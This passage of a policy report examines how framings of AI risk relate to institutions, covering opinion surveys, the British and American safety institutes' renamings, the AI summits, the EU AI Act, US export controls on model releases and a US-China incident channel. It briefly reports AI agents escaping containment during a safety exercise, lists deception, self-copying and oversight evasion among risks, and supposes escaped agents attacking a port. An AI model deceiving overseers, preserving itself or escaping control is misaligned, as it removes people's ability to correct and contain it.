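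This is some evidence against the idea that definitions determine institutions. Someone who calls AI dangerous and then chooses "safety" has given nearly the same answer twice. Perceived danger made little difference to the institutional choices, which were about authority and level. But these categories are very broad. A licensing office and a court that awards damages are both national and public, so the survey could have missed a sharp disagreement over which of them people wanted.

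Elites put less weight on safety than non-elites. Lundgren and Tallberg compared 1,632 people who had a high level of education, a high income and a professional or managerial job with 6,446 who had none of these. The elite group's preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker, and its preference for government over firms was 8.6 points stronger. Part of the gap on safety may reflect where the elites lived. Safety mattered less to Indian and Chinese respondents in general, and more of them counted as having high incomes. The survey put 48 percent of Indian and 35 percent of Chinese respondents in that category, compared with about 13 percent in Britain, Germany and the United States.

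### Legislators who share a worry but not a remedy

American state legislators of both parties expressed similar concern about AI's social and ethical risks, but Democrats were more likely to want formal regulation. Jacobson and colleagues emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states took part. The table shows the percentage of each party's respondents who held each view.

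| View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76 | 70 |
| Governments need to regulate AI formally | 67 | 38 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in policing | 51 | 18 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65 | 29 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in automating work | 30 | 18 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in online recommendations | 53 | 48 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in self-driving cars | 28 | 31 |

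The first two rows suggest that legislators can agree on the problem and still want different institutions. Most Republicans preferred that governments monitor AI and offer incentives without formally regulating it. The rows on policing and weapons complicate this reading, because "social and ethical risks" is vague enough to cover different worries. A Democrat thinking of biased policing and a Republican thinking of social media could both have called such risks a major concern while disagreeing about the problem as well as the remedy. Among the 91 legislators who answered all 12 of the survey's main questions, those more concerned about ethics also tended to be more supportive of regulation, and party was not a prominent part of that pattern.

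Only about 2 percent of those invited took part, and about 43 of the respondents were Democrats. With so few, the true gap on formal regulation could be as small as 10 points. The survey also predates ChatGPT.

Jacobson and colleagues also studied how legislators handled an actual bill. In 2019, a Republican in Idaho sponsored a bill on software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial. The bill originally required proof that the software was free of bias. When opponents disputed that racial bias was a problem, the sponsor began to stress the problem of secrecy instead. Legislators removed the bias requirement and unanimously passed a law that opened the software's documentation to the public, with no exception for trade secrets.

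The new definition of the problem came before the new text of the bill, which is consistent with definitions shaping laws. But the American Bail Coalition, which represents companies that insure bail, was central to drafting and amending the bill. Software that helped more defendants go home without bail threatened its members' business, so they had reason to restrict it whether legislators called the problem bias or secrecy.

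In Illinois, both parties supported a 2019 law that required employers to tell applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans opposed a requirement that certain employers report applicants' race, even though it had no enforcement provisions. Colorado's 2021 bill on discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on a party-line vote. The next year, some Republicans, including vocal opponents of the insurance bill, supported limits on the use of facial recognition by police and schools.

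AI became partisan in these cases when a bill touched on an existing dispute, especially over racial discrimination or the regulation of private business. Advocates can try to avoid this by attaching AI to a more favorable policy area, which Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping". For example, adding schools to Colorado's facial recognition bill made the debate less about crime. All four bills became law, so they provide no evidence of how often the tactic fails.

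### What specialists fear and whom they hold responsible

Specialists in AI risk don't divide neatly by framing either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 of them over three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 completed all three. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously and explain their reasons, then see the others' answers and reasons and may revise their own.

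The experts considered 24 risks over the next five years, rating only those they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Five risks had the highest average severity if organisations and governments added no new safeguards:

- dangerous capabilities, such as deception or skill in designing weapons;
- competition that leads developers to release unsafe systems;
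- the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks;
- concentration of power and unfair distribution of benefits;
- false or misleading information.

Their order means little because the averages ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale. The experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and concentrated power 18 percent. Assuming practical, cost-effective safeguards, their estimates fell to 12 and 11 percent. Inequality and unemployment also stayed above 10 percent, as did environmental harm, though only 34 panellists claimed expertise in that area.

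Catastrophe here covers much more than extinction. More than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or a global collapse of democracy would each qualify. An expert picturing a very expensive cyberattack and one picturing a pandemic could therefore give the same answer.

For nearly all the risks, the typical expert assigned high or primary responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. The experts considered users and affected members of the public the most vulnerable, but much less responsible. The consistency across risks may partly reflect the answer options, which grouped everyone from standards committees to national governments as "governance actors". Saeri and colleagues recommend regulation, liability, compulsory insurance and transparency, but they did not ask the panel which measures would work.

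The panel was also unrepresentative. Of those who gave a region, 79 percent were from North America or Europe, and only two people were from Africa. About 69 percent worked at universities or other research organisations, 4 percent worked at frontier AI companies, and 68 percent were men. Some had nominated themselves, and people who choose to work on AI risk probably worry about it more than other AI researchers do.

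### Why AI experts disagree about catastrophe

A smaller survey, Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), included more of those other researchers. Field emailed 1,090 people and received answers from 111, mostly academics in machine learning. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.

Field found that experts' beliefs fell into two clusters. Some experts saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch off a system that behaved badly, and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. Others expected advanced AI to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. The first group generally wanted developers to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical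 research than the best human scientists. Experts' beliefs about the danger were therefore related to how soon they wanted AGI built, but Field did not ask whether they wanted a licensing authority or a treaty.

The answers also depended heavily on wording. While 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43 percent agreed that such risks were generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, which is consistent if they consider the danger real but exaggerated.

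Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Sixty-three percent of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or had only heard of it. The term refers to the idea that systems with very different goals would all have reason to protect themselves. Respondents who knew the term better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). Causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety.

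The survey included a small test of this explanation. Respondents rated nine statements before and after a short, randomly assigned reading. The reading was either an explanation of AI risk by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a dramatic forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *Wired* article that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, so the test could easily have missed a modest effect. Headlines about extinction did raise concern in the much larger experiments on the public.

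Some of the beliefs Field recorded would be harder to defend now. Of those surveyed, 42 percent agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and 35 percent agreed that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI. In 2026, METR found that AI was speeding up AI research, and OpenAI's agents escaped containment during a safety exercise. Field's survey came before these events, so it cannot show how many people have changed their minds. The Delphi panel answered later and was more concerned, but it consisted of risk specialists, so its answers are not evidence that machine-learning researchers in general have become more concerned.

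### What respondents could not say

The surveys gave advocates of the distributive framing the fewest ways to express what they wanted. Respondents in the seven-country survey were told that AI might replace many jobs, but they were not offered a tax, public ownership or help for displaced workers. Someone who wanted a share of the profits could only choose between safety and innovation. The state legislators saw a list of ten kinds of legislation, none of which would redistribute income or ownership. The Delphi panel could rate inequality as a harm but not choose a remedy for it.

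The studies also gave respondents little opportunity to express the competition framing. The Delphi study treated a race as a cause of unsafe AI but gave no option for the danger of losing one. In the seven-country survey, respondents could favour innovation or national rules without caring whether a rival got ahead. The legislators did have to choose between keeping America's lead in AI and protecting human rights and ethical values, but they were not asked to choose between an export control and a subsidy.

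Misalignment appeared explicitly only in the two expert surveys. Members of the public who feared it could choose "safety against AI harms", but people who feared biased policing could choose the same option. The surveys covered the accountability framing best, because respondents in several of them read about bias, privacy or surveillance, but none included a right to sue among the options.

In a better test, each respondent would rank the four primary harms, then divide a fixed budget among a licensing authority, a complaints office, export controls and payments to people who lose work. If the rankings did not predict how respondents divided the budget, it would be hard to argue that definitions determine which institutions people want.

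## Institutions whose stated problem changed

Surveys measure what people would like governments to build. Researchers can also study a real institution by checking whether its permitted research, hiring, partners and publications change after a government changes its official account of the problem.

A history of this kind can establish the order of events, which sometimes rules out a suspected cause. Documents may also show the mechanism, such as a minister's instruction to drop a topic. But nobody can observe what the institution would have done if it had kept its old name. Governments tend to restate a problem just after an election or a shift in an ally's policy, and either could have changed the institution anyway.

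### Britain's AI Safety Institute

Rishi Sunak's government launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models and study their risks. It was not a regulator and had no say over whether companies released a model. In DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology listed four areas for its first evaluations:

- abilities that could help criminals or hostile groups, for example in cyberattacks or weapons development;
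- effects on society, including privacy harms, biased outputs, psychological effects and discrimination;
- the strength of developers' safeguards;
- loss of control, including a model's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself.

This remit covered the main concerns of both the misalignment and accountability framings.

On February 14, 2025, Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government elected the previous July, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the UK's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would not focus on "issues such as bias or freedom of speech", and that other programmes in the department were dealing with those. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office on threats to citizens, and the institute would keep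 working with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

Freedom of speech was not among the four areas in 2023, although the plan did include disinformation and effects on democracy. Bias was explicitly included, so its exclusion was a real loss. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told The Independent that it was unclear whether the government still had a plan to address such harms (*Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*).

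Kyle nevertheless said that the institute's work "won't change" in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government's press release about the new name. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, added in the same release that its focus had been on security from the start. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* concluded nearly the opposite, that the institute would stop working on free speech, bias and "the risks of AI" and turn to cybersecurity and crime.

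The institute's later work contradicts Computing's account. Kyle warned in his letter that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* announced the first grants under the new name, worth up to £200,000 each, whose purposes included overseeing and controlling highly capable systems. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on making AI systems act as their makers intend. The institute therefore continued its work on misalignment after the name change and probably expanded it.

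Some research on society also survived. In 2025 the institute's researchers helped write *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which reported experiments on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The 2023 plan had mentioned persuasion both as a tool for malicious groups and as a harm to society. Research on persuasion is easier to justify as a security matter than research on biased hiring tools, which may be why it fared better.

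Changes in staff and funding are harder to interpret. The AI Safety Institute (2024) counted two dozen researchers in February 2024 and later reported more than 100 technical staff, but it had been recruiting quickly long before its name changed. The government gave the task force that preceded it an initial £100 million in 2023. The institute's budget in 2026 was about $80 million a year, judging by a comparison with its American counterpart in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. Because the first figure is a start-up fund and the second is an annual budget, they do not show whether the new definition caused spending to rise or fall, but they do show that the institute was not short of money.

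The institute's leadership has had ties to both camps. In early 2026 the interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, according to *AI Security Institute*, an online encyclopedia entry. The chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advised the prime minister on AI.

On this evidence, Kyle's claim was mostly right about catastrophic risks and wrong about bias. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) describes the new name as reflecting a broader mandate that covers safety and security. But the 2023 paper had already included both, and the letter narrowed the mandate.

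### Why Britain changed the name

The institute's narrower focus predates its new name. Before the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, the UK government decided that the summit would concentrate on misuse and loss of control, and leave bias, discrimination and misinformation mainly to existing international bodies. This supports Hogarth's account, since officials ranked the harms in this order under a Conservative government, before Labour wrote the ranking into the institute's remit in 2025.

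The election alone is therefore a weak explanation, especially since Labour kept the old name for seven months. Pressure from the United States, or a wish to please it, fits the dates better. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. In the same week as the renaming, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris AI summit statement. In a speech in Munich on the day of Kyle's announcement, Vice President JD Vance accused European governments, including Britain's, of retreating from free speech. This might explain why Kyle excluded a subject that the institute had hardly been studying. But the timing does not prove that anyone in Washington asked for the change, and the press release must have been ready before Vance spoke.

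The government also openly stated a commercial motive, saying that a revitalised institute would raise public confidence in AI and so increase its use and economic growth. The same press release announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, warned that scrutiny "under the banner of security" could be superficial and lead to systems being approved for defence before they were ready. Khlaaf also wanted evaluators insulated from industry partnerships. The institute had some insulation because a separate government unit negotiated the Anthropic deal, but Anthropic also said it would keep working with the institute on research and evaluation.

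In July 2026 a new prime minister broke up the technology department. The UK government moved the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office, together with responsibility for AI strategy and for getting the civil service to use AI (*Machinery of Government changes*). The institute still describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, so this time its stated problem did not change with its department. Governments reorganise for many reasons, and the Institute for Government, a think tank, considers most of the break-up a return to how Whitehall worked before 2023.

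### America's AI Safety Institute

The US AI Safety Institute also dates from November 2023. It was part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its original job, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), was to define the risks of AI systems and offer guidance on reducing them. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

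Lutnick gave the centre several tasks that come from the competition framing. It would compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, track the state of international competition, and look for backdoors and foreign influence in rivals' systems. It would also resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and help ensure that the United States dominated international standards.

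The US AI Safety Institute lost some freedom to study speculative dangers when it was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Those examples don't include loss of control, though "such as" leaves room for it. People who fear misalignment worry that the risk might not be demonstrated until it is too late to prevent the harm.

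The centre remained in NIST, still relied on voluntary agreements with developers, and still had no power of its own to stop a release. Chris MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, called this the continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name, and credited support from industry, the public and both political parties. Carvao (2025) saw a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. Each description fits part of the record. The testing programme continued, but the centre's published reports began to change. In late 2024 the old institute had worked with its British counterpart on published tests of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In September 2025 the renamed centre published a long evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, comparing its models with American ones on performance, cost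 and security. Recent items on NIST's website include one on GLM-5.3, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. The change in output followed the new list of tasks and matched it, as one would expect if the definition of the problem mattered.

One project continued almost unchanged throughout the period. In February 2025, while the body was still the AI Safety Institute, it agreed to develop tests with Scale AI. The first, DualChem, appeared in October 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). It consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or harmful purposes. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were right about half the time, and the best scored roughly 67 percent. The models usually answered even the questions they identified as potentially dangerous. Officials chose chemistry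 as the subject, and tests of this kind suit a safety institute, a security institute and a centre for innovation equally well.

### A second renaming

By the time DualChem appeared, the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In September 2026 Trump had said he would officially rename artificial intelligence "superintelligence", while backing industry self-regulation and promising to keep America's lead over China (IANS, *Trump plans to rename AI ‘superintelligence’*, 2026). Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that the federal government then adopted the term, which some experts consider more aspirational than accurate.

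This case comes close to isolating the effect of a name. The centre's description of itself in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* opens with the wording of Lutnick's 2025 statement, with "SI" in place of "AI". Trump used "superintelligence" as praise for the whole technology, whereas people who fear misalignment use it as a warning. A researcher who counted words in government documents would therefore wrongly conclude that the misalignment framing had prevailed in Washington in the autumn of 2026.

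Meanwhile the centre had problems unrelated to its name. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that its director had lasted only days in April and the next one a few months, leaving the head of NIST to run it as well. It gets $10 million a year, the same amount Congress gave the AI Safety Institute in 2024. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this will let politicians soften its findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more money.

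The Associated Press also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress began asking in August why its reports on the safety of certain systems had stopped appearing. This slightly overstates the halt, because NIST has since issued a draft on measuring how much AI helps people do things they otherwise couldn't, with comments open until February 2027, and a guide to handling incidents during training and evaluation. But guidance on testing models doesn't replace test results, so the complaint in Congress still has merit.

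The presidential election could instead explain the 2025 changes. Lutnick acted under Trump's direction, and a new administration would probably have redirected the institute whatever it was called. The election may have changed the agency through the new definition, since Lutnick's list set out what staff were to work on. Leadership turnover and a small budget explain the centre's problems in 2026 better than any definition does. Its written remit barely changed after June 2025, yet it went from publishing evaluations to a silence that worried Congress.

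The British and American governments removed "safety" from the names of their young institutes within four months of each other, but the similar name changes evidently did little to determine the institutes' funding or work. The British institute kept a large budget and expanded its work on control. The American one operates on about an eighth of that budget, although most of the leading developers are in the United States.

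### Four summits, four hosts

The AI summits have changed their stated problem more visibly. The table lists them from Bletchley Park to New Delhi. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) gives the attendance figures for Bletchley Park, Paris and New Delhi. The signatory figures come mainly from the published declarations.

| Summit | Attendance | Signatories | Main promises | Who was heard |
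|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | About 100 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Study frontier risks together, develop safety tests, support a research network | Invited governments, companies and experts |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | Leaders online, ministers in person | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 and the EU; not China | Define thresholds for severe risk, link safety institutes, promote innovation and inclusion | Governments, and companies making their own safety commitments |
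| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | Over 1,000 | About 60 countries, including China and India; not the US or UK | A platform for AI in the public interest; studies of AI's effects on energy and jobs | Governments, companies and civil society groups, some of which signed |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | 600,000 recorded | 91 countries and organisations, including the US, UK, China and Russia | Voluntary frameworks on access to AI, skills, science and energy | A huge public; company heads on the main stage, civil society at the margins |

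The attendance figures are not directly comparable because Bletchley Park was a closed meeting, while New Delhi included a public exhibition. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) puts New Delhi's attendance at 300,000, half the recorded number. The number of New Delhi's endorsers also grew after the event. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) lists 88 at the close, an Indian embassy's copy lists 89, and Vikaspedia, an Indian government information site, lists 91.

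The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) uses "risk" or "risks" 18 times and "safety" 12 times. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) uses "risks" once and "safety" four times, two of them in a sentence thanking the earlier summits. CEPA, a think tank, reported that the New Delhi declaration never uses "risk" or "safety", and neither word appears in the full text (AI Impact Summit, 2026).

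The earlier wording is missing from the New Delhi text because most of the substance is missing too. At Bletchley Park, governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and of problems keeping AI aligned with human intentions, and they also affirmed the need to deal with bias, privacy and accountability. None of this is in the New Delhi text, which doesn't mention human rights either. Its signatories recognised "the importance of security in AI systems", but the remedies they listed are technical solutions, suitable policy frameworks and measures that industry adopts voluntarily. The word "voluntary" appears ten times. The text keeps a mild version of the distributive framing, in which the problem is that many countries lack affordable access to AI, but the signatories did not say who should pay for that access.

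In Seoul, ministers agreed that severe risks could come from models that helped people make chemical or biological weapons, or that evaded human oversight by deception or by copying themselves. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by the Australian government, includes their plan to identify thresholds beyond which such risks would be severe, and to develop proposals before the summit in France. They missed that deadline, and the Paris statement does not mention thresholds, noting only the voluntary commitments made at the earlier meetings. The new host had defined the problem differently, and there was no permanent secretariat to keep the unfinished work on the agenda.

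Attendance also changed. The closed session on safety testing at Bletchley Park brought together ten countries, the EU and the leading Western AI companies, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). China signed the main declaration but did not take part in that session. New Delhi was the first summit in the series that people could attend without an invitation, but wider attendance did not give them much influence over the summit's text. Alanoca and Okolo describe civil society organisations being shut out of the main discussions on the day the technology executives appeared. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, criticised these exclusions at the only all-women panel, which was held in a distant room in the last session of the last day. The summit's dates also clashed with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan.

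The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration (New Delhi, 18-19 February 2026)* (2026) is a revised draft that officials circulated on February 10, more than a week before the leaders met. It is almost identical to the final version and doesn't contain the words "risk" or "safety". Earlier drafts might show whether India never included the words or another government had them removed.

### Who moved the summits away from safety

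American pressure is a popular and partly convincing explanation for the summits' shift away from safety. In Paris, Vance attacked Europe's "excessive regulation", and the United States refused to sign a statement that still mentioned safety. A year later, it endorsed one that left safety out. But the Trump administration did not choose the title "AI Action Summit", which leaders in Seoul were already using in May 2024, six months before Trump won the election.

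The hosts' interests explain more. Britain wanted to become a centre for safety research, and said so when it founded its institute. CEPA reports that France used its summit to announce €109 billion of investment. According to NewsX, India's technology minister said that the New Delhi summit had brought in more than $250 billion in infrastructure commitments. India also has a reason to emphasise access that is unrelated to attracting investors, since it is a large country that mostly uses technology built elsewhere. Velasco and colleagues criticise the whole summit series for letting hosts drive the agenda.

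The New Delhi declaration also suited American sellers. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, repeated there that the United States rejected global governance of AI, then offered American chips, cloud services and models as a route to national independence. The declaration promoted the spread of AI and bound nobody, so it was easy for his government to sign. India's influence on the text is difficult to separate from America's because both wanted much the same wording.

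The four summits had four different hosts, and the framing changed with the host each time, so no one can say what New Delhi would have produced under the title of "safety", or what Britain would have written had it hosted again in 2026. Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which suggests that a government's own definition of the problem does not strongly constrain what it will sign.

Safety work continued elsewhere. The scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley Park has become the International AI Safety Report. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, presented the 2026 edition in New Delhi, including its sections on testing for dangerous capabilities. Brookings found that the renamed American centre was still convening an international network of safety institutes, and the British and American bodies have run a joint exercise. Framing seems to change less in bodies with employees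 and a standing task than in declarations, which each new host rewrites.

### Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, and the United Arab Emirates is due to host in 2028. Velasco and colleagues propose separate tracks for participation, a lasting secretariat, and technical meetings to continue work on frontier AI as the public events grow. Alanoca and Okolo want civil society groups to help design the agenda and call for financial support for participants who cannot afford Geneva, one of the world's most expensive cities. They are wary of the setting because Geneva already hosts the annual AI for Good summit, where almost half of the previous year's speakers came from technology companies.

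The wording of the Geneva declaration will be informative because so much has happened since New Delhi, including the escape of OpenAI's agents during a safety exercise. If the declaration omits loss of control even after these incidents, the hosts' and sponsors' interest in growth must be powerful. If "safety" returns, the incidents will be a more likely cause than anything specific to Switzerland, particularly if governments that signed in New Delhi ask for the word themselves. A return to the thresholds that ministers planned in Seoul, with a date and a body responsible for finishing them, would be a firmer sign of a renewed focus on safety than the word itself.

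## Laws and bodies that serve several framings

Britain could endorse both the Bletchley Park and New Delhi declarations partly because neither was binding. A binding law is harder to agree on, so legislators often build a majority by responding to several definitions of the problem at once. Officials also apply powers designed for one purpose to another. Both practices are evidence against the idea that each framing leads to its own kind of institution.

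### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its stated aims include improving the internal market, promoting the uptake of trustworthy AI, protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, and supporting innovation. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on July 27, 2026. The table shows how the amendment affected each part of the law. The new dates come from *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

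| Part of the Act | Problem it addresses | Effect of the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | Violations of fundamental rights | Added "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and policing | Discrimination and unfair decisions | Postponed from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 |
| Duties for AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices | Injury from faulty products | Postponed from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 |
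| Duties for the most capable general-purpose models | Systemic risk | Starting date of August 2025 unchanged |
| Supervised test schemes and lighter burdens for small firms | European competitiveness | Some relief extended to mid-sized companies |

The duties for high-risk uses are the core of the accountability framing's programme. A company that sells hiring software in the EU will have to check its data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible, and an employer will have to tell applicants that it uses such a system. The delay leaves applicants without these protections for another 16 months. It also exempts more software, because the duties generally don't apply to systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless the maker later changes the design significantly.

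The EU's legal powers did much to shape these duties. The EU can harmonise rules for its single market but has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights. The European Commission therefore adapted its system for toys and machinery, in which manufacturers check their products against technical standards and attach a CE mark. This was a ready-made solution of the kind Kingdon described. This approach suits lift brakes, because engineers can agree on how to test them, but a standards committee has no comparable way to settle whether a hiring tool is fair. Unfinished standards were one of the official reasons for the delay.

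The rules on general-purpose models are better evidence that definitions matter, because legislators changed the text after the perceived problem had changed. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no duties for such models. Legislators added duties later, and in December 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT, they agreed on a separate tier for systemic risk, even though France, Germany and Italy had resisted binding rules that might hold back European developers.

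The Act presumes systemic risk in models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. It defines systemic risk to include harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and the preamble mentions losing control of a model that does not follow human intentions. Developers must assess and reduce these risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The same duties therefore suit people worried about misalignment, discrimination or foreign spies. They suit the last group only in part, because the Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

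The amendment delayed protection for job applicants but added it for people whose faces appear in fake sexual images. *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (European Commission, December 2026) describes the ban, which began to apply on December 2. Systems already in use harm both groups, so the accountability framing cannot explain why the amendment treated them differently. Schneider and Ingram's theory offers a better explanation. Officials gave employers and software companies more time because they have political power and fairly good reputations, and banned nudification apps because their makers have neither.

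### Release controls without a licensing law

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists its aims as strengthening cybersecurity, protecting critical infrastructure and keeping the United States ahead in AI. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that the order also called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and that it disclaimed any licensing requirement.

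On June 12, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice. A developer may legally decline to join the voluntary framework, but its lawyers will take Anthropic's case into account.

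Congress wrote the export control laws to keep sensitive technology away from foreign adversaries. In June the government used them like a safety licence, taking a model out of use after its developer had judged it fit for release. Advocates of the misalignment framing had asked for the government to have that power. An administration that describes AI mainly as a contest with China exercised a version of it without needing a new agency or a vote in Congress.

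The original purpose of export controls still limits how officials can use them. The controls rest on national security and foreign policy grounds, which would cover a model that could help someone attack a power grid. It is hard to see how those grounds would cover a model that rejects job applicants who have cared for a parent. An agency created to license AI could require licenses for both.

A licensing law would also normally provide published criteria, written reasons and an appeal. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export control decisions from the usual requirements for public comment and the usual route for challenging an agency in court. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, but such cases are difficult and slow, and a company losing sales every day has good reason to negotiate instead. Congress can demand documents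 and hold hearings. Customers who lost access and people who think the models should have stayed off the market have very little recourse.

As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026). Without the criteria, outsiders can't check whether officials would treat an equally dangerous model the same way if it came from a rival or from a company closer to the White House. This matters to people in every camp. Someone who fears catastrophe, for example, needs to know that the next dangerous model will also be stopped, and one successful withdrawal gives little assurance of that.

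### The US-China incident channel

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. In May 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to new talks, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first session took place in September as part of a round of trade negotiations. The two governments used their trade channel for AI because it was already working.

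Hours before meeting Xi in Washington on September 24, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", claimed that China agreed, and added "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice (Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026)). Yet according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), by the end of the visit the two countries had agreed on a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They would also sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

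The U.S. and Chinese announcements used different names for the subject. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's account that both sides would call AI "super intelligence" and that the talks would be the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The Chinese announcement, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), refers only to "artificial intelligence".

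An incident channel can serve both the misalignment and competition framings. Suppose AI agents escape from an American laboratory and break into a Chinese port's computers. Officials in Beijing would have to decide quickly whether this was an accident or an attack. A warning from Washington would help them contain the agents, as someone worried about loss of control would want. It would also make retaliation less likely, which matters to someone who sees the countries as rivals and fears an accidental war. In the stag hunt described earlier, a record of honest warnings could give each side more reason to expect restraint from the other.

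Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that the US and Chinese governments both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together" (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). A warning system requires less of them than a joint limit on development would, because neither side has to slow down.

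On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI there on November 19, but it is unclear whether the Dialogue held its next round that month. Neither the official Chinese account nor Bessent's description of the results mentions a session.

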